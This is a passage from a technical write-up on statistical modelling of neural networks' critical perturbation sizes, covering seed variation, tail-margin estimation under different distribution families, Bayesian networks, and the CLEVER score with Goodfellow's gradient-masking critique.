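Φ((m − ln ε) / √(τ² + σ²)).

At the perturbation size where this average is 50%, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between networks is

√(arcsin(ρ) / (2π)).

We can apply both formulas to the published seed results if we treat the certified share as robust accuracy. The first formula fits the three MNIST averages with exp(m) = 0.0071 and a total standard deviation of 0.17. Matching the measured standard deviation of 28.9 points at ε = 0.007 then requires ρ to be about one half, so τ and σ are both about 0.12. With these values, the model predicts standard deviations of 21, 29 and 23 points at the three perturbation sizes, close to the measured 22.3, 28.9 and 20.5.

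The extreme variation in certified robustness therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 12% in the median ε*. The average certified share falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small shift in ε* moves dozens of images across the threshold.

On Mars Frost the curve is much flatter, since ε has to triple for the average to fall by 38 points. After a correction for the noise from using 100 images, the same calculation gives a τ of 0.11 to 0.14 at the four middle perturbation sizes, 0.20 at the smallest and 0.30 at the largest. The seed therefore seems to affect ε* about as much on Mars Frost as on MNIST, although the standard deviations in percentage points mostly differ by a factor of four or five.

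Reporting the median makes the networks look less variable, but it hardly makes methods easier to compare. Suppose a new method raises every ε* on MNIST by 10%. A researcher who compares medians needs about 26 networks per method to detect this with 80% probability. The same change raises average robust accuracy at ε = 0.007 by about 20 points, and a researcher who compares that instead needs about 32. The advice to train several networks therefore applies to both measures.

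### Robustness or ease of verification?

A σ of 0.12 is suspiciously small, since it would mean that the images in Le and Cao's study were almost equally robust. The values derived earlier for three MNIST networks from Bosman and colleagues were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.66.

Time-outs could produce this pattern. The verifier's bounds get looser as ε grows, and it may start to run out of time on most images at about the same ε. Le and Cao count only successful proofs and do not report how many of the other queries ended with an adversarial example and how many ended without an answer. Queries often went unanswered in Bosman and colleagues' work on small convolutional MNIST networks.

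If most of the missing proofs are time-outs, the 28.9 points mainly measure how much the networks differ in how easy they are to verify. An attack on the same images at 0.008 would help settle this, because every adversarial example it found would confirm a real failure. The Mars Frost results are also harder to interpret because Le and Cao verified that the prediction stays the same, which can be true even for a misclassified image, and about 16% of the images are misclassified.

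### How networks inform each other

A hierarchical model also improves the estimate for each single network. Let ȳ_j be the mean of ln ε* over n images for network j. If m, τ and σ are known, the best estimate of μ_j is a weighted average,

w ȳ_j + (1 − w) m, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

This example uses τ = 0.12 from the seed study, σ = 0.5 as in network A and a typical median of 0.041. If ten images from a new network give an estimated median of 0.030, w is 0.37 and the model raises the estimate to 0.036, because a sample of ten could easily be this low by chance. If 100 images give the same estimate, w is 0.85 and the model raises it only to 0.031. The model reduces the standard error of ln ε* from 0.16 to 0.10 with ten images, but only slightly with 100.

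Pooling overestimates the robustness of a network that really is unusually fragile. This is a bad error for a safety claim, so the analyst should also report the estimate from that network alone. Pooling makes sense only for networks that the analyst could not have ranked by robustness in advance, so conventionally and adversarially trained networks should not share one value of m.

The spread σ can also vary between networks, and a hierarchical model can estimate how much weight to give a prior guess for it. The σ values of Bosman and colleagues' three networks differ by much more than sampling error would explain. They suggest a weight of only about 8 degrees of freedom, compared with the 20 chosen by eye in the section on credible intervals. Three networks are far too few to estimate the weight reliably, but 20 may be too high.

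For the average robustness of a method, it pays to spread the measurements over many networks. The estimate of m from J networks with n different images each has the variance

(τ² + σ²/n) / J.

With τ = 0.12 and σ = 0.5, measuring 100 images on one network gives a standard error of 0.13, and measuring 1,000 on the same network only reduces it to 0.12. Ten images on each of ten networks give 0.06, from as many measurements as the first plan. If training a network costs c_t and measuring an image costs c_m, the best number of images per network is

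(σ/τ) √(c_t / c_m).

If one measurement takes three and a half hours, this gives about two images per network when training takes one hour and about 42 when training takes 350 hours. These numbers apply only to estimating m. An analyst who wants margins needs more images per network to estimate σ_j.

The formula assumes that each network is tested on new images. If all networks share the same images, the model needs a term b_i for how fragile image i is in general. Adding more networks then doesn't remove the error from an unlucky choice of images. That error cancels when two methods are compared on the same images, so sharing images works well for comparing methods but poorly for estimating a method's overall level of robustness.

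The result depends on the prior for τ when there are few networks. The 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten networks, and from about 0.5 to 6 times with three.

### Regression on features of the network

Networks also differ for reasons an analyst knows, such as depth or training method. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has a regression for this purpose, the accelerated failure time model. With ε* in the place of time, it says

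ln ε*_ij = β₀ + β₁x_1j + … + β_k x_kj + σ z_ij,

where x_1j to x_kj are features of network j. If z is normal, ε* is log-normal, and other choices of z give the Weibull and log-logistic families. The coefficients have a simple meaning, because increasing x₁ by one multiplies every quantile of ε* by exp(β₁). A coefficient of −0.1 for each extra layer, for instance, would mean that each layer lowers the median and the 5% margin alike by about 10%. Censored values enter through the likelihood for intervals, as before.

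A single factor for all quantiles is a strong assumption. The invented network B has a median 22% above A's and a 5% margin 12% below A's, so no single factor can describe the difference. Adversarial training also seems to violate the assumption, since it changes the shape of the distribution. One remedy is to let σ depend on the features. Another is to let the acceleration factor change over time, as *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* (2020) does. For ε*, the effect of a feature could then change with the perturbation size.

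The regression also needs the term τu_j for differences between seeds. Suppose a researcher trains one network of each of two architectures that are equally robust on average, and measures each network on 100 images. With τ = 0.12 and σ = 0.5, a regression that treats the 200 values as independent finds a "significant" effect of architecture in 45% of such studies. With 1,000 images per network, the figure rises to 80%, because the extra images make the estimate of the difference between those two particular networks more precise.

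### What "failure time" has meant so far

The published regressions of this kind use other quantities in place of ε*. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) define survival time as the time until a false classification, measured in seconds of computation for generating an attack. Perturbation size is only one of the explanatory variables. They tested residual networks with 18 to 152 layers against six attacks, with several simple defences, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

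Deeper networks survived longer, but in the regression, prediction time accounted for most of the difference. This is almost built into the measure, because an attack has to run the network, usually many times, so a slower network takes longer to attack even if the successful perturbation is no larger. Meyers and colleagues also conclude that the gains of deeper networks come from latency more than from inherent robustness.

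*Survival of the Cheapest* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, compares three graphics cards and finds that survival time (the time to a successful attack) is about 20% longer on the Nvidia L4 than on the more expensive V100. This makes the difference from ε* even clearer, because ε* cannot depend on the graphics card, apart from rounding. Survival time is still useful for judging whether breaking a model costs less than training it, which both papers set out to measure.

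Neither paper estimates a distribution over inputs. Meyers and colleagues attack 100 images at once and assume that each takes the same time, though they acknowledge that some are almost certainly easier to attack than others. Their choice of family also offers little guidance for ε*, because the log-normal model has the best AIC of three families in the later paper and the worst of four in the earlier one. In the earlier paper, the exponential model's AIC is also about 11,000 points better than the Weibull's. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull's AIC should be at most 2 points worse if both models were fitted by full maximum likelihood to the same data with the same features.

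Li and colleagues counted conversation turns until a language model's first wrong answer. They included the identity of each of nine language models as a feature and let changes of topic affect each one differently. This raised the number of explanatory variables from 12 to 53 but lowered the Weibull model's prediction error only from 0.180 to 0.175. The separate coefficients can be used to compare those nine language models but not to predict the robustness of a tenth, which would require treating the coefficients as draws from a common distribution, as in the hierarchical model.

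### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it is a distribution over networks. For a given input, each draw of the weights w has its own critical size ε*(w), so a drawn network has some probability of being robust at ε. The robustness distribution F instead fixes the network and varies the input. The distribution over weights also differs from the variation between seeds, because it is a posterior and not the distribution of networks that a training procedure produces.

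In 2019, Cardelli and colleagues estimated the probability that a network drawn from a Bayesian neural network is robust at a given input, in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their algorithm draws a set of weights, checks the resulting network with a verifier or an attack, and repeats this until the estimated share of robust networks is precise enough. They allowed an error of 0.075 and a 7.5% risk of exceeding it, which requires at most 292 draws for each input, and fewer than 200 if the probability is close to 0 or 1.

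Nobody can compute the posterior of such a network exactly, so Cardelli and colleagues compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates draws whose distribution approaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, in this case a normal one. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network. Using a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, they tested whether changes to a small part of the image could move the output probabilities by more than a set tolerance. As the permitted change grew, the probability of robustness fell gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and less gradually with variational inference. With dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, as if all the drawn networks were nearly identical.

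The three methods had similar accuracy, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout understates the uncertainty about the weights. In terms of the hierarchical model, the choice of approximation largely determines τ, and an analyst who relied on dropout would conclude that networks hardly differ in robustness.

Later work replaced the statistical estimates with guaranteed bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* checks whole boxes of weights at once and adds up the posterior probability of the safe ones. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, obtained bounds up to 40% tighter on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They note that complete verifiers for ordinary networks don't carry over directly, because the weights are variables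 too and are multiplied together across layers.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* also distinguishes the robustness of the drawn networks from that of the final decision, which for classification uses the average of their output probabilities. The decision can be wrong even when nearly all the networks are right. For example, if 95% of the drawn networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 51% at some altered image, and the other 5% give it zero, the average is 48%. It is also possible that every drawn network has an adversarial example near the input but the average has none, if different networks fail on different altered images. For one picture of a 50 km/h sign, the method proved that the average probability of the correct class stays at or above 81% for every change of up to 2/255 per pixel.

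Several papers had claimed that averaging over the posterior makes Bayesian networks inherently robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the code behind some of these claims and traced the apparent robustness to implementation errors. They then trained networks with four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and found that even simple attacks on the averaged prediction succeeded against all four.

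## How much do the conclusions depend on the chosen family?

For the invented network A, changing the family moves the 5% robustness margin by about an eighth and the 0.1% margin by a factor of 2.5. The larger difference is also harder to check, because a sample of 100 inputs usually has no value below the 0.1% margin.

### Three families with the same mean and spread

Suppose a very large sample gives ln ε* a mean of −3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A log-normal, a log-logistic and a Weibull distribution can all have exactly these two values. The log-logistic then has α = exp(−3.2) = 0.041 and β = π/(0.5√3) = 3.63. The Weibull has k = π/(0.5√6) = 2.57 and λ = exp(−3.2 + 0.577/k) = 0.051, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The p-quantiles are

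- exp(−3.2 + 0.5z_p) for the log-normal,
- α(p/(1 − p))^(1/β) for the log-logistic,
- λ(−ln(1 − p))^(1/k) for the Weibull.

| Quantile of ε* | Log-normal | Log-logistic | Weibull | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0408 | 0.0408 | 0.0443 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 0.0179 | 0.0181 | 0.0160 | 1.13 |
| 1% | 0.0127 | 0.0115 | 0.0085 | 1.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0087 | 0.0061 | 0.0035 | 2.52 |

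A log-normal fit to exact values uses only the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, so it gives the same curve whichever of the three distributions is true. An engineer who trusts this fit and limits perturbations to 0.0087 expects one input in 1,000 to fail. About one in 270 fails if ε* is log-logistic, and about one in 94 if it is Weibull.

The opposite mistake, fitting a Weibull to log-normal margins, is safer because it understates the network's robustness. A Weibull fitted by maximum likelihood to a large sample from the log-normal network A has k = 2 and λ = 0.052. Its 5% margin is 0.012 instead of 0.018, and its 0.1% margin is 0.0017 instead of 0.0087. The close agreement at 5% in the table therefore depends on matching the mean and standard deviation. The two families' estimates can differ more when each is fitted by maximum likelihood.

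Researchers also choose different families for similar data. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models the minimum perturbations of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a "zero-inflated Gaussian", a normal distribution with extra probability at zero for misclassified images.

### Why the sampling interval misses this error

With 100 inputs from network A, the log-normal confidence interval for the 5% margin runs from about 0.015 to 0.021. All three values in the 5% row lie inside it, so at this sample size sampling error matters more than the choice among these three curves.

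The same method gives an interval of 0.0066 to 0.0107 for the 0.1% margin, which excludes both the log-logistic and Weibull values. The interval reflects only the uncertainty about μ and σ, and 100 typical inputs determine both quite well.

With more inputs, the interval for the 5% margin only gets narrower around the log-normal value of 0.0179. With 1,000 inputs, it runs from about 0.0171 to 0.0188. If ε* actually follows a Weibull distribution with a true 5% margin of 0.0160, the nominal 95% interval contains the true margin in about 68% of samples of 100 inputs and 5% of samples of 1,000. Under the same Weibull distribution, the interval for the 0.1% margin almost never contains the true margin at either sample size.

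With 100 exact measurements, AIC usually separates a log-normal from a Weibull. Telling a log-normal from a log-logistic is much harder, because the expected AIC difference is only about 2 points. These comparisons also depend mostly on typical inputs, so a network whose ε* is log-normal for 99% of inputs and has a heavier tail for the rest would usually look log-normal.

### A ranking that changes with the family

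In an invented network H, ln ε* has a mean of −2.65 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Its typical input is more robust than network A's, but its ln ε* values are more spread out. The next table gives both networks' 1% margins under each family, with the families matched to the same means and standard deviations.

| Family assumed for both networks | Network A | Network H | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
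| Log-normal | 0.0127 | 0.0139 | H |
| Log-logistic | 0.0115 | 0.0120 | H |
| Weibull | 0.0085 | 0.0079 | A |

On the logarithmic scale, the 1% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean in a log-normal, 2.53 in a log-logistic and 3.14 in a Weibull. H's mean is 0.55 higher, and its standard deviation is 0.2 larger. The larger standard deviation lowers H's 1% quantile by 0.47, 0.51 and 0.63 respectively, so H has the lower 1% quantile only under the Weibull.

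Under all three families, H is ahead at the 5% margin and A is ahead at the 0.1% margin. The order changes at a tolerated failure share of 0.3% for the log-normal, 0.7% for the log-logistic and 1.6% for the Weibull. Whether H or A is ahead at the 1% margin therefore depends on the family.

A significance test does not prevent this error. With 2,000 separate images per network, a typical log-normal analysis would estimate H's 1% margin to be larger than the other network's by 2.3 standard errors. If both distributions are Weibull, that difference is statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

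Comparisons can also be wrong when the two networks have differently shaped distributions. If one distribution is log-normal and the other is Weibull, but both have the same mean and standard deviation of ln ε*, a log-normal analysis gives identical estimates for both, although their true 1% margins differ by a factor of 1.5. This could easily affect comparisons of conventional with adversarial training, because adversarial training seems to change the shape of the distribution.

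### Mixtures of classes

Differences between classes can make all the simple families wrong in the same direction. Suppose 10% of a network's inputs show one fragile digit, with a median ε* of 0.015, and the other 90% have a median of 0.050. Both groups are log-normal with σ = 0.4. A single log-normal fitted to a large sample then gives ln ε* a mean of −3.12 and a standard deviation of 0.54.

| Quantile of ε* | True mixture | Single log-normal | Error |
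|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0473 | 0.0443 | −6% |
| 5% | 0.0148 | 0.0183 | +23% |
| 1% | 0.0090 | 0.0127 | +41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.0084 | +42% |

The estimated median is nearly right and slightly conservative, but the estimated margins are much too high, so a good estimate of the median is not evidence that the margins are right. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 100 inputs would also usually miss the problem, since the two distribution functions differ by at most 0.067.

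Even the correct overall margin can be misleading here. At a perturbation size of 0.0148, 5% of all inputs fail. Nearly all of these are images of the fragile digit, and about half of that digit's images fail. The 5% margin is 0.0078 for the fragile digit and 0.026 for the other digits.

The mix of classes can also affect which network appears more robust. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found, on three MNIST networks, that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. Testing the same number of images per digit does not fully equalize the mix, because misclassified images are excluded. For relu_4_1024, all 100 test images of a zero remained, but only 83 of the 100 images of an eight did.

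In ecotoxicology, a fit can go badly wrong when the data contain a sensitive subgroup. Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025), in *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, repeatedly drew 15 species from larger sets of toxicity data and estimated the concentration that is hazardous to 5% of species. For the chemical aniline, the typical estimates were four to eight times the value from the full data. Five measurements on water fleas lay far below the rest, and none of the five distribution families could account for these measurements when the sample missed them.

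### Values at the top of the search range

Some inputs may withstand every perturbation size the analyst tests. Bosman and colleagues tested sizes up to 0.399, while the study of individual digits went up to 0.8. Recording such an input at the highest tested size distorts the estimated margins even of fragile inputs.

Suppose an adversarially trained network has log-normal ε* values with a median of 0.30 and σ = 0.5. About 28% of its inputs withstand every perturbation up to size 0.399. If the analyst records all of these as exactly 0.399, the fitted σ falls to 0.38. The estimated 5% margin rises from 0.132 to 0.147, and the 0.1% margin rises from 0.064 to 0.084, an error of 32%. Removing the spread among the most robust inputs narrows the fitted curve on both sides, so the least robust inputs appear more robust than they are.

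Using the censored likelihood, 1 − F(0.399), for each of these inputs removes the bias if the family is correct. But none of the families can be exactly right near the top of the range, because they have no upper limit and robustness often does. Changing every pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so any image that does not belong to the class the network assigns to uniform grey has an l∞ critical size of at most 0.5. For networks with a mean ε* near 0.3, this limit may noticeably compress the upper half of the distribution.

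An analyst who cares about margins can reduce the influence of the upper half of the measurements by censoring it. Each value above the median then contributes only the probability of exceeding the median, and the exact values below it determine the shape. This makes the estimate less precise, since half of the measurements carry little information.

### Checks on held-out inputs

An analyst can test the 5% and 1% margins directly by fitting the family to one part of the sample and checking whether about 5% and 1% of the remaining inputs fall below the fitted margins. If ε* is Weibull but the fit is log-normal, as in the table of three families, the true shares below these margins are 6.6% and 2.8%.

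This check needs many inputs. Suppose the analyst rejects the fit when a count below the 1% margin at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time under a correct model. With 100 held-out inputs, rejection requires at least four below the margin, and the test detects the Weibull tail only about three times in ten. With 400 inputs, it detects the tail nearly eight times in ten. Neither rate accounts for error in the fitted margin, and samples of this size can't usefully test a 0.1% margin.

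The analyst can check the smallest value without splitting the sample, by simulating many samples from the fitted model and comparing their smallest values with the observed one. For network A and 100 inputs, the smallest value lies between about 0.007 and 0.017 in 95% of simulated samples. An observed minimum of 0.003 would count against the log-normal tail if a second verification confirmed it. A Bayesian analyst draws new parameters from the posterior for each simulated sample, which widens the range slightly.

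### Several families side by side, or an average

Reporting the margin under several families is the simplest way to show how much the choice of family matters, and it requires no further verification queries. However, the spread of these margins is not a confidence interval, and close agreement between them does not prove that they are right. In the aniline example, every family overestimated how safe the chemical is.

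A model average combines the families into one estimate. A common choice gives family i the weight

w_i = exp(−Δ_i/2) / Σ_k exp(−Δ_k/2),

where Δ_i is the difference between its AIC and the lowest AIC. For a typical sample of 100 inputs from network A, the log-normal gets a weight of about 72%, the log-logistic 28% and the Weibull 0.02%.

Iwasaki and Yanagihara tested this method, with a small-sample correction to AIC, on 35 chemicals and five families. They used the 5% quantile of each chemical's full data set, which covered more than 50 species, as the reference value. On average across the chemicals, the middle 95% of the averaged estimates ran from about 0.16 to 5 times the reference, compared with 0.25 to 6.3 times for the log-normal alone. Averaging performed no better than a single log-normal or log-logistic, although they had expected it to reduce the large errors. The Weibull and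 gamma families tended to give lower values, and the family with the best AIC on the full data did not always give the closest estimate.

The study is a limited guide to neural networks. With just over 50 species, the reference value depends on the two or three most sensitive ones and is itself uncertain. Iwasaki and Yanagihara also advise against families that often give overly cautious estimates, but excess caution is a smaller fault in a safety claim.

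The estimate also depends on how the analyst averages the families. Averaging the three 0.1% margins (0.0087, 0.0061 and 0.0035) with equal weight gives 0.0061. Averaging the three distribution functions and taking the 0.1% quantile gives 0.0049, because the Weibull contributes most of the fragile inputs. Under the averaged distribution, 0.18% of inputs have margins below 0.0061, so only the second method gives the margin at which 0.1% of inputs fail.

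An analyst can also choose the weights by stacking, which means picking those that give the combined distribution the best total score on inputs not used to fit it. The usual scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. But *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can guarantee the right tail, because a forecast can have a different tail from the true distribution and still score almost as well. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result and argues that such scores offer no gain if they can only indicate whether a forecast has the correct tail.

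The theorem concerns the extreme end of the tail, but the same difficulty arises at practical margins. Suppose a forecast matches network A's distribution except that it moves 0.2% of the probability to values spread evenly between 0 and 0.005. Its 0.1% margin is 0.0025 instead of 0.0087, but if A's distribution is correct, its expected logarithmic score is only 0.002 per input worse. If the forecast with the fragile inputs is correct instead, a single such input would be strong evidence for it. But 82% of samples of 100 would contain none, and the wrong tail would then score slightly better.

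### Flexible mixtures and rank intervals

A mixture of two log-normals can represent a fragile subgroup that a single curve misses. But it has five parameters instead of two, and in the example with the fragile digit, a sample of 100 contains only about ten images for estimating the location and spread of the weaker group. With exact values, the likelihood can also grow without limit as one component shrinks onto a single measurement. Interval probabilities F(b) − F(a) avoid this because they never exceed 1, but the fitted component may still describe only one odd image.

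If the groups are the classes, the analyst does not have to infer them from the ε* values. Fitting each class separately and adding up the weighted distribution functions gives a margin for each class and one overall. This takes more measurements; Bosman, Münz and colleagues used 100 test images per digit. A hierarchical model over the classes can reduce the number needed, but it carries the same risk for an unusually fragile class as for an unusually fragile network. Subgroups within a class can still distort the fit.

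The rank interval doesn't require choosing a family, but it needs a large enough sample. With n independent inputs, the smallest measured value is a 95% lower bound only for margins at failure shares above roughly 3/n, which is 3% for 100 inputs and 0.3% for 1,000. A two-sided 95% interval for the 0.1% margin, with 2.5% error on each side, needs at least 3,688 inputs, or about 13,000 hours of processor time at three and a half hours per input. With a smaller sample, any claim about that margin has to assume a shape for the tail.

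### What a report should state

The fitted parameters alone do not let a reader judge a robustness margin. A report should also give:

- **The inputs.** How the analyst drew them, how many there were of each class and how many the network misclassified. It should also say whether they came from the training or the test set. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found a significant difference between the two for the network net once they had about 1,000 images from each.
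- **The measurements.** The norm, the verifier, the time limit, the grid and the top of the search range. Bosman and colleagues propose three measures of quality: the average verification gap, the share of inputs with time-outs or memory errors inside the gap, and the share with no answer at all. The number of values at zero and at the top of the range belongs here too.
- **The whole curve.** *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends showing robust accuracy at every perturbation size instead of one. Plotting the measured curve with the fitted one, and a quantile plot for the lower tail, shows where they part.
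- **The fit.** Which families the analyst tried, which one they chose before seeing the data, and how the likelihood treats censored values. Each family's margin should appear next to its AIC and the held-out checks.
- **The limit of the data.** The rank interval for every margin that allows one, and a clear label on any margin that lies beyond it.

For a typical sample of 100 inputs from network A, the report could give the 5% margin as 0.018 under both the log-normal and the log-logistic family, with a 95% rank interval of 0.014 to 0.022. The Weibull gives 0.012, but its AIC is about 16 points worse. For the 0.1% margin, the log-normal, log-logistic and Weibull fits give 0.0087, 0.0057 and 0.0017, and 100 inputs are too few to check any of them.

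## What can extreme value theory estimate?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. It requires an assumption about how the tail behaves, but not a parametric family for the whole distribution. Its best-known use in robustness research is the CLEVER score, which estimates ε* for a single input without a verifier. The theory could also describe the lower tail of ε* across inputs, but none of the studies discussed here has tried this on verified values.

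### Two limit theorems

Take the largest of n independent draws from a distribution and let n grow. The maximum usually drifts upwards, so it has to be shifted and rescaled before one can compare different values of n. In 1928 Fisher and Tippett found that if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution at all, this can only be one of three types, and Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, write all three types as one formula. With y for the rescaled maximum, it is

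G(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)),

which becomes exp(−e^(−y)) when the shape parameter ξ is zero.

| Type | ξ | Upper tail of the original distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | positive | falls like a power and never ends | log-logistic |
| Gumbel | zero | falls faster than any power, with or without an upper limit | normal, log-normal |
| Reverse Weibull | negative | approaches a finite upper limit like a power | uniform |

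The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the easiest case. The largest of n draws is below 1 − x/n with probability (1 − x/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−x) as n grows. This limit is a reverse Weibull distribution with ξ = −1.

A second theorem, by Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975), concerns all the values above a high threshold u, not only the largest. If the maxima have one of the three limits, the amount by which a value X exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

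P(X − u > t | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with the same ξ and a scale σ that depends on the threshold. For ξ = 0 the right-hand side is exp(−t/σ). If ξ is negative, no value can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ, so fitting the distribution also gives an estimate of the largest possible value.

Neither theorem gives the sample size or threshold at which the approximation becomes good. For some distributions, no rescaling makes the maximum converge to one of the three types. For example, if a variable has only finitely many possible values, the maximum of a large enough sample is almost certain to be the largest of them.

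### CLEVER: an estimate for one input

The section on families used a rough formula for ε*, the lead of the correct class divided by the size of the lead's gradient. The formula becomes a guaranteed lower bound if the gradient at the input is replaced with the largest gradient anywhere nearby. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct class over one rival class, and let K be the largest size of its gradient within a distance R of the input x₀. A change of size d, up to R, can reduce the lead by at most Kd, so the rival cannot overtake before the change reaches

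g(x₀) / K.

K is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the lead can change in that region. With a lead of 3 and K = 60, the input is safe against this rival for perturbations of size up to 3/60 = 0.05. Underestimating K as 50 gives 0.06, which overstates the safe distance that can be guaranteed.

Computing K exactly is an NP-complete problem, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore proposed to estimate it from random samples:

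1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the region around the input, compute the gradient of the lead at each, and keep the size of the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood. Its distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below the endpoint a.
4. Use the fitted endpoint as the estimate of K. The score is g(x₀)/a, or R if that is smaller.
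5. To cover errors in favour of any class, repeat all this for every rival and take the smallest score.

The largest gradient in the sample can't exceed the true K and usually falls short of it, so the method extrapolates to an endpoint. Each pairing of an image with a rival requires 512,000 gradients. On the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used, this takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that 50 or 100 batches, which take a fifth of the time or less, usually gave similar scores.

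The theory behind the third step has gaps. Weng and colleagues argue that the limit must have a finite endpoint because the gradient is bounded, but a bounded variable can also have a Gumbel limit, which has no endpoint. They also prove in their appendix that the size of the gradient takes only finitely many values in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so the maxima have no limit of any of the three types. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit in such a network, although the fit can still be good because there may be so many values that a feasible sample looks smooth.

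The samples also lie far from the errors. Weng and colleagues set the radius R to 5. An l2 ball in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image has 99.96% of its volume in the outermost 1% of its radius, so nearly every uniform draw lies at a distance of about 5. Their attacks found adversarial examples at average distances of 1.1 to 1.5. The true maximum over the larger ball would still be a valid K, but hardly any samples come from the part of the ball where the adversarial examples lie.

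### Fit tests and attacks

Weng and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check how well the reverse Weibull fit each image's maxima. The fit passed on at least 98% of images for ten of their eleven networks. It passed on between 93% and 98% of images for the other, an MNIST network with a modified ReLU, depending on the norm and the rival class.

This is weaker support than it seems. The test should reject even a correct distribution on about 5% of images by chance, but for four of the networks it rejected none, probably because the parameters were fitted to the same maxima being tested. A fitted curve can also match the 500 maxima well but have the wrong endpoint, and the score uses only the endpoint.

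A comparison with attacks is more informative, because a valid lower bound on ε* cannot exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. The table gives some of the published l2 averages for attacks that try to change the network's prediction to a particular class. "Runner-up" is the class with the second-highest predicted probability.

| Network and rival class | Average distance of the attack | Average CLEVER score |
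|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, runner-up | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, modified ReLU, least likely class | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, runner-up | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, runner-up | 0.287 | 0.234 |

In two of these rows the average score exceeds the average attack distance, so the score must have been too high on some of the images. The same is true for 5 of the 33 published l2 averages. On individual ImageNet images, the score exceeded the attack distance in at most 4% of cases for MobileNet and ResNet-50, but in 15% to 25% of cases for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in those cases.

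In l∞ the opposite problem is more common. On the convolutional MNIST network, the average score against all rival classes was 0.057, while the better of two attacks needed an average perturbation of 0.288. The score may not be a lower bound, but if it is, the true average could be anywhere between these values. An older method based on slopes between pairs of points did much worse. For targeted attacks on the same network, it gave average values of 0.83 to 1.00, although an attack succeeded at 0.21 to 0.31.

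The CLEVER score also may not correctly rank networks by robustness. The convolutional network had the lowest CLEVER score of four MNIST networks but ranked second by l2 attack distance.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) raised the main objection within months, by constructing networks that score very high but are no more robust than before. The construction works on any fragile network and rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters it. The rounding barely changes the network's behaviour, but it makes the output constant between levels, with a jump at each step. Random points almost never fall exactly on a step, so every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score indicates perfect robustness.

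CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then satisfies the method's conditions, but the ramps can be arbitrarily narrow. If they cover one part in 10¹² of each pixel's range, the chance that any of the 512,000 points in an MNIST run lands on a ramp is about 0.04%.

Goodfellow points out that such a construction also arises by accident, because computers round numbers. A saturated unit can have a gradient so small that the computer stores it as zero, and CLEVER does not detect this. He sums up his objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Attacks that follow the gradient fail for the same reason, so CLEVER shares a weakness of the method it was supposed to replace.

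Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can ignore the rounding when computing gradients and use the underlying network's gradient at the rounded image. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network. Coarser colours lowered the average score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115. Neither change made the network look more robust, which is the expected result if these steps only hide the gradient.

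The reply deals with rounding that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows why the gradient is missing may get reasonable estimates, and he was concerned about users who do not know. Better gradients also do not solve the more basic problem that random samples can miss the steepest point.

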